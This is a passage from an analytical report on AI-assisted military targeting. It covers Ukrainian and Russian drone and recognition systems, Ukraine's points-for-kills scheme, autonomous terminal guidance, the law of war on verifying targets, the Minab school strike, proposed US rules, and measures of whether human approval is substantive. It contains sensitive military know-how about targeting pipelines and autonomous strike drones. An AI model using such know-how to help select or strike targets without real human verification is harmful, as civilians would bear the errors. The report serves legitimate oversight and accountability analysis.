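| Final approach | None, or machine learning that tracks the target | The pilot | A target that has moved, or a person who has just arrived | Anything that happens after the video link fails |
| Recording the result | Video archive | A surveillance crew, then analysts in Kyiv | A miss or a false claim | It is too late to prevent a wrong strike |

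The pilot's last look may be the most valuable of these checks because it provides new evidence. An analyst who reopens a file often sees what the previous analyst saw, whereas an attack drone films the target from closer and usually from another angle. A surveillance drone may also be watching. *Inside the spring offensive giving Ukraine fresh cause for optimism* (Tucker, 2026) describes a battalion's chief of staff watching the attack drone's video while an officer calls out "Six minutes to target". The chief of staff could presumably still call off the attack during those minutes.

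The display that Méheut and Konovalova saw also gave reviewers a useful warning by using orange frames when Russian equipment and Ukrainian forces were hard to tell apart. Otherwise, Russian equipment had green frames and Ukrainian forces had blue. By contrast, Patriot crews in 2003 saw a missile symbol with no sign of doubt. But none of the colours the reporters list stands for a civilian.

The software once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, but a human check caught the error and nobody died, according to Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She says in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that the military concluded that a person must confirm each identification. Her account is second-hand and describes only one error.

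### Speed and volume

Strikes have become much faster. An officer in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that it used to take at least 20 minutes from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds, and now takes three to five. GIS Arta can turn a target into a fire mission in 30 to 45 seconds, according to New America, but that figure excludes the time before someone identifies the target.

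The largest reported time saving came from removing paperwork. Ukraine's 8th Corps tested a part of Delta called Target Hub, which lists the units available to hit a target as soon as someone enters it. Crews no longer write a target report and wait for a decision from above, which sometimes took up to three days, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026). The old procedure gave a higher headquarters the chance to object. But staff reading a report probably knew less about the object than the crew who had filmed it, so removing this step may have done little harm to identification. The harm could be greater for targets in towns, where someone at headquarters might know who else uses a building.

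Ukrainian officials said in September 2024 that Avengers was identifying up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank. The defence ministry now says the software takes about 2.2 seconds to detect an item. That figure excludes the time the operator takes to confirm the detection.

The ministry also credits Avengers with a rate of 70 per cent, but sources differ on what this measures. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) calls it accuracy, while Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the system detects 70 per cent of all targets. If Janes is right, the system misses 30 of every 100 vehicles in view, and the figure does not show how many of its detections are wrong. An operator needs to know this when a frame appears on the screen.

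Software also seems to examine only a small part of the video. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* says that Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, or over two million a month. Janes says the detection system processes more than 100,000 a month. If both figures count streams in the same way, the system processes less than 5 per cent of them. CSIS's March 2025 study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, similarly found that people still did most of the classifying and logging. It described software that prioritised videos of heavy fighting over videos of empty fields.

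Ukraine recorded 105,798 confirmed drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, when the average was about 8,300 a day. These counts include hits on individual soldiers, shelters and enemy drones, and a hit does not always destroy its target, so they are not comparable with the number of targets struck in Iran.

The work is also spread over many people. NV, a Ukrainian news site, counted more than 420 drone units in the points scheme by mid-2025. If 420 units had made all of October's hits, each would have averaged about 20 a day, shared among its crews. A crew that flies a drone to each target has to spend minutes on it. High volume weakens review most when a few people approve a long list, and drone crews at the front seldom work that way.

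### Points for confirmed hits

Since August 2024, Ukraine has awarded points to drone units for hits that they can prove on video. Units spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online government shop. Brave1, the state agency that devised the scheme, sums up its philosophy as "The more you destroy, the more you receive." Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that the National Guard's 1.7 million points were worth $195 million, or about $115 a point. At the 12 points that officials gave for an infantryman in 2025, killing or gravely wounding one would earn a unit equipment worth about $1,400.

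Officials change the point values to steer what crews attack. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, the reward for killing a soldier rose from two points to six in 2025. It then doubled that autumn. In December 2026 the defence ministry set the reward for shooting down a jet-powered drone at five times the reward for an ordinary one (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). Mykhailo Fedorov, who launched the scheme and is now defence minister, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes."

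The scheme works more like a reward than a quota. The Phoenix programme set each area a number of people to remove, whereas a Ukrainian unit with no points still receives its normal supplies. But units also compete, and the military ranks the best scorers each month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Andriy Poltoratskyi, a drone commander, says in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* that even the highest commanders compete, though the competition stops when the Russians launch an offensive.

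President Volodymyr Zelensky came closer to setting a quota in January 2026, when he called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level" and said the armed forces' task was to guarantee it, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Officials counted about 35,200 in April, so commanders would have to inflict more losses to reach that level. Raising the reward for hitting soldiers may have helped increase the number, but Russia was also hiding its vehicles and sending more small groups on foot, which gave drone crews more soldiers to attack.

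Soldiers have described units gaming the points scheme. One told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. That wastes drones, but it is different from reporting enemies who don't exist. The points can also save lives, since the analysts who award them said a captured Russian earned ten times as much as a dead one.

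Video makes the count much harder to inflate than the body count in Vietnam was. The Washington Post reports that each claim needs at least two videos, typically one from the attack drone and one from a drone watching it. Analysts in Kyiv then decide whether the target was hit or destroyed. They work outside the units that earn the points, but Averre reports that they are specialists at Brave1, the agency that runs the scheme.

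The analysts' review may also have a volume problem. Spending five minutes on each of October's 8,300 daily hits would take about 86 analysts working eight hours a day. The official totals include only confirmed hits, not the claims analysts rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is.

The analysts see the video only after the strike, so they can refuse the points but cannot prevent the attack. Crews might still avoid doubtful targets if they know analysts will watch the video, provided the analysts look for unlawful strikes as well as false claims. The analysts who spoke to the BBC described only categories of damage. The Post describes one submission in which a Russian soldier raises his hands above his head as the drone reaches him, then runs. He may have been trying to surrender or may have panicked, and the Post does not say whether anyone in Kyiv considered the question.

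Crews also choose what to submit. A crew that killed a civilian by mistake would earn nothing by sending the video and might incriminate itself, so the archive of confirmed hits probably contains few such errors. This also matters for the recognition software, which Averre reports Ukraine trains on about five million labelled battlefield images, most of them from Delta. The Avengers team tests its models on separate images, including camouflaged tanks, which helps it measure false detections, but it would also need many images of civilians to measure errors involving them.

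### Russian practice

Russia has been slower than Ukraine to link its drones, commanders and guns. Its troops long relied on a hiking app for maps and on Discord, a chat service for gamers, to share live drone video. Russian military scholars estimate that their forces are one and a half to two years behind Ukraine's, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which draws on Russian military journals and more than 150 channels on the messaging app Telegram. In August 2025 the defence ministry announced Svod, a system meant to give units a shared picture of the battlefield. Field trials were due that autumn.

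Two programs, Glaz and Groza, were already in wide use. A drone operator using Glaz puts a crosshair on a target and clicks once to send its coordinates to a teammate's tablet. Groza calculates how to aim the guns, and a fire direction officer passes the result to the crew. When the first shell lands, the drone operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. The programs cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. The drone operator makes the main identification. The officer receives a complete set of firing data, but CSIS describes no separate step in which he confirms what the target is.

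Machine learning plays a larger part in Russian drones than in Russian command software. CSIS found that the Russian military considers its image recognition fairly mature and its text analysis experimental. Under official doctrine, AI makes forecasts and recommendations, and a commander decides. The doctrine is evidence of what the military intends, but it doesn't show how carefully officers check targets in practice.

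Russia also records its strikes. In 2025 the defence minister ordered a database of losses inflicted by drones, and staff linked each operator's video to a personal number. The number can show who flew the drone, but not whether a person hit by it was a soldier. CSIS writes that the link prevents operators from falsifying results, though its evidence comes from a ministry video that it considers probable propaganda.

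Attacks on civilians in Kherson, a Ukrainian city near the front, show the limits of human control. In September 2024 a Russian drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, for nearly 300 metres as she cycled to an appointment, then dropped a munition that injured her neck, leg and rib. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) verified two videos recorded by the drone and posted by Russian military-affiliated channels. The operator had a live view of a woman on a bicycle, so neither poor information nor deference to software is likely to explain the attack. A reviewer who is willing or ordered to attack civilians does not protect them, even with a clear view.

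### Why the front differs from Gaza

Most targets at the front are soldiers, vehicles and weapons that a crew can recognise by sight. A pilot who sees a howitzer has seen nearly everything that makes it a target. Lavender's nominations depended on whether a man belonged to an armed group, which a camera usually cannot show. The officers who listened for a male voice learned little about whether he did.

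Errors are also discovered sooner. A second drone films the result, and if Ukrainian forces hit their own troops, complaints would follow within hours, much as they did when an allied aircraft went missing in 2003. A pilot who hits a decoy may find out when the video shows no secondary explosion or crew. The feedback is weaker when the victim is a civilian whom nobody on the attacker's side knows.

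The Post reports, however, that the zone along the front where drones search for targets has widened to between 18 and 24 miles. An area that wide can include villages where people still live and drive. ZIR, a Ukrainian maker of recognition software, told CSIS that its product can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. But soldiers also use ordinary cars, so the pilot cannot tell from the type of vehicle whether the people inside are soldiers or civilians.

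### Deep strikes and occupied towns

Strikes far behind the front rely more on earlier intelligence. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026) describes soldiers in a cornfield who launched drones at bases, ammunition depots and air defences dozens of kilometres away in the occupied east. One soldier used a laptop to program each drone with its target. If such a drone sends back no video, the last check happens before launch, and the laptop would not show that a depot had since become a shelter, which is the weakness behind the Minab strike.

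Some long-range drones still have a pilot, who can check the target before the strike. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russian developers began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones at scale around January 2026, which extended the range of piloted drones.

In occupied towns, Ukrainian forces depend partly on reports that civilians send through chatbots, and an informer may be mistaken or have a grudge, as in the Phoenix programme. Other reports come from soldiers' group chats and intercepted Russian calls. A program called Griselda extracts names and places from these two sources and puts them on Delta's map. Its founder told CSIS that it cuts the human work by 99 per cent, which means far fewer people read or hear the originals. Operators can send a drone to look at the place,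 but a building that houses soldiers may resemble the one next door. CSIS found that dense towns often confuse both the recognition software and well-trained operators.

### When jamming removes the pilot

Both sides jam the radio links between pilots and drones, and the usual remedy is software that takes over near the end of the flight. Once the pilot selects a target, the drone follows it without further help. CSIS reports that drones with this guidance hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without it. The higher hit rate is a strong reason to use the software, even though it leaves a person less time to change the decision.

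The period without control can be long enough for the situation at the target to change. Recognition software can lock on from about one kilometre away on average, and up to two in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover one kilometre, during which a car might pull up beside the target. In a strike described in *Ukranian Drones*, people chose a building that Russian soldiers were using, and a pilot handed control to a Bumblebee drone as it approached. The drone then lost its link, and nobody could have stopped it before it hit an outer wall.

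Experienced pilots often prefer to fly the last part themselves. Andreasen says they hit more reliably that way and can notice when the software has locked on to the wrong thing. This is compatible with CSIS's figures if guidance mainly helps novices and drones under heavy jamming. Guidance also makes novices more useful, since CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, but a pilot with half an hour's training may be a poor judge of what is on the screen.

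Some Russian drones may have no pilot to check the target before a strike. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage of a drone that killed three people. The code is good evidence that the drone could recognise objects, but it does not by itself prove that nobody was steering. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that drones with autonomous guidance hit Kyiv on 2 December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* maintains that nobody has fielded full autonomy, though Russia's V2U drone comes closest. CSIS's definition also requires a drone to plan its own route and decide how to attack, so a drone could choose whom to kill without counting as fully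 autonomous.

Ukraine could build fully autonomous drones by combining a recognition chip with a navigation chip, Bondar told GZERO Media, but its forces do not allow full autonomy because the software still makes too many mistakes. Bondar describes the human check as a safety measure more than an ethical one. If its main purpose is to protect Ukrainian soldiers, commanders may drop it once the software reliably tells the two armies apart, even if it still mistakes civilians for soldiers. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

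## Does the law require each recommended target to be checked?

The law of war has no specific rule for software that recommends targets, but its rule for anyone who plans or approves an attack applies regardless of who or what proposed the target. On the most convincing reading, that rule requires someone to check each target whenever a check is feasible. It does not specify how long the check must take or what it must include, so armies with very different practices can all claim to comply.

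### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike points out that this wording requires a current assessment. A label that was accurate in 2013 may therefore be useless in 2026.

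Two further provisions cover doubt that remains after verification. If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. The same presumption applies to places normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them binding, still requires them to verify targets. Just Security and Human Rights Watch both treat the duty as customary. The Pentagon used to deny in its law of war manual that customary law included the presumption of civilian status, but it revised the manual in 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

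States also disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol says that even slight doubt obliges an attacker to seek more information. Britain declared on ratifying the protocol that the presumption about people applies only when substantial doubt remains. The protocol gives no percentage, but a one-in-ten chance that a man is a civilian is more than slight, and many people would call it substantial.

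### What counts as feasible

Britain defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele, a researcher in Munich, lists the main circumstances as the available information, the time for verification and the technical means.

Courts judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have believed at the time. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this test to Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. It held that a force may not attack a person if, on the information available, it is unreasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. Commanders therefore have a defence if careful intelligence work misled them, but a much weaker one if they could easily have learned the truth and didn't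 try.

Commanders who attack from a distance have to rely on other people's reports, but Gbele notes that they remain responsible for assessing how reliable those reports are. She argues that this responsibility extends to software, and that a commander does not meet it by placing a person at the end of the process if an opaque or poorly tested system has shaped what that person sees.

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo explains that planners can choose which data a targeting platform uses, and that the platform can flag old data and prompt someone to look at newer images. She argues that if planners used such a platform and failed to set it up properly, that failure would itself break the duty to take feasible precautions. But a well-configured system can still be wrong about a particular building.

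### May a commander rely on a known error rate?

Suppose a careful sample shows that 90 per cent of the names on a list are correct, and a commander wants to strike without checking each one. The commander can argue that every belief about a target is only probable. If an informant who is right 90 per cent of the time can justify an attack, it is not obvious why equally reliable software cannot.

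Some legal writing supports this argument. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, and Michael Schauss argued in a 2019 article that the law sets no fixed level of certainty for targeting, and that what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, including the target's value and the harm a mistake would do. In 2000, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing campaign wrote that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if the precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases.

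But neither source establishes that an average is enough. Schmitt and Schauss discuss how sure an attacker must be about a target, but leave open what the attacker must do to find out. The committee asked whether a few bad strikes proved that NATO's precautions were inadequate. It did not suggest that a good record would allow NATO to stop taking precautions.

The protocol's wording favours the stricter reading, since it refers to the particular objectives that someone is about to attack and to doubt about whether "a person" is a civilian. Gbele also writes that each strike is individual and needs its own verification. The Red Cross maintains that people must make the legal judgements about an attack, with software as an aid. Israel's Supreme Court came close to deciding the question in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, long before Lavender. It required thoroughly verified information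 about the identity and activity of the person to be killed, and careful verification in cases of doubt.

The number of people on the list also matters. If 90 per cent of names are correct, the chance that 100 names drawn from it are all correct is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. A commander who strikes all 100 can be almost certain of hitting people who are not militants, without knowing which ones. This near certainty cannot by itself make the strikes unlawful. Striking 1,000 targets from a list that is 99 per cent accurate makes at least one mistake about as certain, so hardly any large bombing campaign would be lawful under that rule.

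The better argument against relying on the average error rate is that the law imposes two separate requirements. The attacker must have reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful, and must also do everything feasible to verify it. The error rate can contribute to those grounds, but it cannot satisfy the duty to verify if someone could have checked the file. A commander who relies on the rate alone would therefore have to show both that the remaining doubt was acceptable and that no further check was feasible for that target.

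The second condition would have been hard to meet if Lavender was used as the officers who spoke to Abraham described. The Washington Post reported that analysts could open the information behind a prediction. If so, at least some officers who confirmed only a junior suspect's sex could have checked more. The IDF avoids this legal problem by insisting that analysts examined every target, so its dispute with the officers is mainly about facts. It has not argued that the sample made individual checks unnecessary.

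### When the attacker sets the pace

The enemy sometimes determines how much time there is to verify a target. A crew that sees a rocket launcher preparing to fire may have only a minute, and nobody could reasonably expect them to spend an hour on research. But in a planned campaign, the attacker decides how many targets to strike and when.

If a commander orders 1,000 strikes for the next morning but has 12 analysts who can properly check only 288 nominations a day, 712 targets will go unchecked. The commander may say that checking the rest was not feasible. This argument has some merit, because speed can have military value. Hitting air defences and missile launchers all at once may prevent the enemy from using or moving them, and the British definition of "feasible" includes military considerations. Armies also cannot train hundreds of analysts overnight.

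These reasons do not apply equally to every target. A mobile launcher may be gone tomorrow, but a building that has been in a database for ten years will still be there. Article 57 also applies to those who plan attacks, and its duty of "constant care" continues throughout planning, according to Just Security. So the duty already applies when the commander chooses the number of targets. If commanders' own deadlines could excuse them, they could weaken the duty by ordering more strikes.

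A real shortage of time may excuse a commander for not checking a target, but it does not remove doubt about that target. The presumption still forbids the attack if the doubt is serious enough. The commander of the 12 analysts could lawfully strike an unchecked target only if the existing evidence for it was good, and would have to delay striking the others.

### Was the Minab strike unlawful?

In the American strike on the school in Minab, these rules applied to a fixed target that planners had time to examine. Gbele cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's argument that the military could presumably have identified the school, since journalists did so from public sources. Human Rights Watch called the strike a violation of the laws of war, and Just Security concluded that relying on data years out of date was very hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible".

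Just Security treats this failure separately from the missile's hitting a civilian building. It considers an attack aimed at a civilian object unlawful on its face, whatever the attacker believed. The United States instead considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. Even that test doesn't clearly excuse the strike, because a belief based on a neglected file may be unreasonable even if it is sincere.

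Whether it was a war crime depends on what those responsible knew or intended:

- Just Security applied the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. The treaty requires intent and knowledge, and an attack based on an outdated database entry "falls well short".
- Bo, of the Asser Institute, thinks that gross failures to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She considers the failures at Minab so apparent that it would be difficult to argue that nobody had at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians.
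- Human Rights Watch counts reckless violations as war crimes and asked investigators to consider whether this was one.
- The UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Part of the disagreement is about whether recklessness is enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it in the Galić case, whereas Just Security reads the Rome Statute more strictly. The evidence has also changed since Just Security and Bo wrote, because CNN's sources have since said that officials bypassed repeated warnings about outdated intelligence. Someone who ignores such a warning looks more reckless than someone who never received one. But a warning that a file is old does not show that the building is a school, so ignoring it would not prove that anyone knowingly attacked children.

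According to Just Security, a court martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic. Prosecutors would need to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. The offence covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst who failed to update the database. It would also be hard to use if the failure was spread over many people and a decade of reviews.

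### Rules written for weapons

Most of the newer rules on military AI cover weapons that select targets and largely leave out software that only recommends them. The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, requires testing, senior review of some systems, and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including some that point out possible targets to an operator, but a program such as Maven, which sends planners a list of targets, is not itself a weapon.

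The directive is also only a policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. In June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warned that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from killing people without real human control. The same month, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

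The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have a similar gap. Government experts in Geneva have been negotiating under a treaty on conventional weapons, and their 2025 working text includes a call to reduce automation bias among operators. The text describes an autonomous weapon as one that can engage a target without human intervention. A person who approves names from a ranked list would not be operating such a weapon, so the call would not cover them.

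More than 50 states, including the United States, have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers military AI in general. It calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not binding, and it treats the bias mainly as a training problem. Training might help an analyst notice weak evidence in a target's file, but it would not give more time to an officer whose superiors expect an answer in 20 seconds.

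### What Congress has proposed

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills on military AI that senators introduced in May and June 2026. None of the bills specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. The annual defence bill, which the armed services committees of both chambers approved in June, includes parts of some of these proposals. The table lists the clauses that bear most directly on recommended targets and the bipartisan bill from July.

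| Proposal | Does it reach software that only recommends? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| House committee's defence bill | Yes, including target development and engagement recommendations | The Pentagon must write or revise guidelines |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Partly: its rules cover autonomous weapons and military AI | Human judgement, records of target selection, and a database of failures and near misses |
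| Senator Adam Schiff's bill | Only as part of a weapon system | A named commander is accountable for each engagement or type of engagement |
| Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill | It covers AI systems for the use of force | Error rates no higher than those of trained people |
| Bipartisan bill, July | Yes | Commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years |

The House clause has the widest scope, but it lets the Pentagon decide the content. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension to planning software a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight in the same article but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improved.

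Slotkin's test puts the error-rate argument into legislation. It could keep bad software out of use, but it would not limit how many people the software recommended as targets. The July bill comes closest to requiring a check of each target.

Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require systems to keep records of target data, decision logic and what operators did. Investigators could use these to reconstruct a review after a strike. Systems would also have to show operators the quality of the underlying data in real or near-real time, which might have helped at Minab. The bill would make the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon accountable, regardless of how much AI contributed. That would prevent a commander from blaming the software, but an officer that senior is usually far from the evidence and may see only a summary.

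Testing could be a weak point in the Senate committee's version. Liang reports that that version relies on the Pentagon's office of operational testing, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The issue returned to Congress on 16 September, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights but cannot write legislation. The five listed witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to Oliverio, their central warning was that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

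In March, Brown's organisation had urged the Pentagon to publish its findings on Minab and discipline or prosecute those responsible, and Congress to examine how US forces tell civilians from combatants. It also opposed basing targeting decisions "solely" on AI recommendations. An army could comply with a ban worded that way by adding almost any human step, such as checking the target's sex.

In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask Pentagon officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the defence bill on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). Negotiations between the two chambers may have changed or removed the committee clauses from June.

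## How can one measure whether approval is substantive?

The most direct measure of substantive review is the share of false nominations that reviewers reject. In a war, usually nobody knows which nominations were false, so auditors have to use indirect measures, such as the length of each review, or run tests with known answers.

Regulators of civilian AI have the same difficulty. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that reviewers have been trained and that the system has a stop button, or run an experiment to count the errors reviewers catch. The experiment costs much more and its results may not apply to other settings, but a system could pass the checklist even if its reviewers caught no errors.

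### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of machine nominations that reviewers reject, but it does not show whether they reject the right ones. Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are false, and each rejects 100, an override rate of 10 per cent. Reviewer A rejects at random and catches about 10 of the false nominations, so about 90 of the 900 approved are false, or 10 per cent, the same share as before the review. Reviewer B reads the files and catches 80, so only 20 of the 900 approved are false, or 2.2 per cent.

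Signal detection theory describes how people tell a real signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error after seeing some evidence of one.

*Reliable Measurements of Threat Detection* (2003), an article on airport screening, gives the usual formula for sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate). In target review, the hit rate is the share of false nominations that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct nominations rejected. The function *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Reviewer A rejects 10 per cent of each kind, so *d′* is zero. Reviewer B rejects 80 per cent of the false nominations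 and 2.2 per cent of the correct ones, so *d′* is 0.84 + 2.01 = 2.85.

The table adds Reviewer C, who is as sensitive as B but needs to be surer before rejecting anything.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False nominations rejected, out of 100 | 10 | 80 | 50 |
| Correct nominations rejected, out of 900 | 90 | 20 | 2 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 5.2% |
| False share of approved nominations | 10% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
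| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

Reviewers A and C need different remedies. A might do better with more time, better evidence or more training. C can already tell which nominations look wrong but may be afraid of annoying a commander who wants more strikes, and a better screen would not remove that fear.

The override rate is most informative when it is very low and someone has separately measured the accuracy of the nominations. If 10 per cent of nominations are false and reviewers reject only 1 per cent of all nominations, at least 90 per cent of the false ones are approved, even if every rejection is right. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an external audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That might be reasonable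 if the software was right about 95 per cent of the time, but not if it was right only 80 per cent of the time.

A high override rate is not reassuring by itself either. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed research on people who oversee software and found that they are generally bad at judging when to overrule it. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants, and Green considers most of these overrides harmful. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a survey of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

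Despite these findings, reviewers can sometimes help. Green also cites an evaluation of child welfare software in Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the software's errors. In targeting, a wrong rejection usually does much less harm than a wrong approval. Even Reviewer A's random rejections would spare about 10 people or places that were not lawful targets. But a commander could spare as many without any review by deleting a tenth of the list at random.

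### How long the review took and what the reviewer opened

Software can easily record the time between opening a nomination and approving it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a legal minimum for a similar measure, requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for some urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obviously wrong attack, but it would be a poor standard for target nominations because the 20-second checks that Abraham's source described in Gaza would easily pass.

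The time a proper check takes depends on the question. The EDPS notes, for example, that it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows someone driving than to decide whether the driver is breaking the law. An operator may need only seconds to recognise a howitzer on video but hours to decide whether a man belongs to an armed group. Auditors should therefore time each type of nomination separately. They should also check how the times are distributed, since a ten-minute average could mean that half the nominations got 20 minutes and the other half got a few seconds.

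A very short review is stronger evidence of a cursory approval than a long review is of a substantive one. If it takes two minutes to look through the photographs and call records, a reviewer who approves after 20 seconds cannot have relied on them, unless they had already studied the file. A reviewer who takes 20 minutes may have studied the evidence, but may instead have been on the phone or waiting for slow software.

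A log of which items the reviewer opened can show that nobody looked at the evidence, but not that anyone understood it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for successful monitoring: the right information must be available, people must notice the relevant clues, and they must interpret them correctly. A log is evidence only about the first. A reviewer could open a photograph of the school in Minab and miss the sports field, or see it and assume that it belonged to the naval base.

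The log would be more useful if it recorded the date of each item and whether the software had already used it. For Minab, investigators could ask whether the last reviewer opened any image taken after the fence went up.

### Comparing independent judgements

If two people review the same nominations without seeing each other's answers, auditors can compare the results. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for software that identifies people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. Under the rule, which Langer and colleagues reprint, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the rule for police and border agencies where applying it would be disproportionate, and the Act does not apply to military systems.

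The overall rate of agreement between reviewers is misleading when rejections are rare. Two people who each approve 90 per cent of nominations at random will agree 82 per cent of the time, and two people who approve everything will always agree. The number of rejections they share is a better measure. Two reviewers like A, each rejecting 100 of the 1,000 nominations at random, would share about 10 rejections. Two reviewers like B would share about 64 if they made their mistakes independently. An auditor could see this difference without knowing which nominations were false.

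That comparison fails if both reviewers make the same mistakes. They may have read the same outdated database entry, or both may distrust nominations from a particular informer for no good reason. The EDPS distinguishes reviews done in parallel from reviews done in sequence, in which the second person sees the first person's decision. Reviewing in sequence lets the second person reflect on that decision, but also gives them a reason to defer to it. Most military approval chains run in sequence, so the signatures on a file are not independent judgements.

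Auditors can also compare each reviewer's judgement of a file before and after seeing the machine's answer. Reviewers record their own judgement first, then see the answer and make a final decision, much as participants in the West Point experiment did. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that people who see a machine's output first tend to notice the information that fits it.

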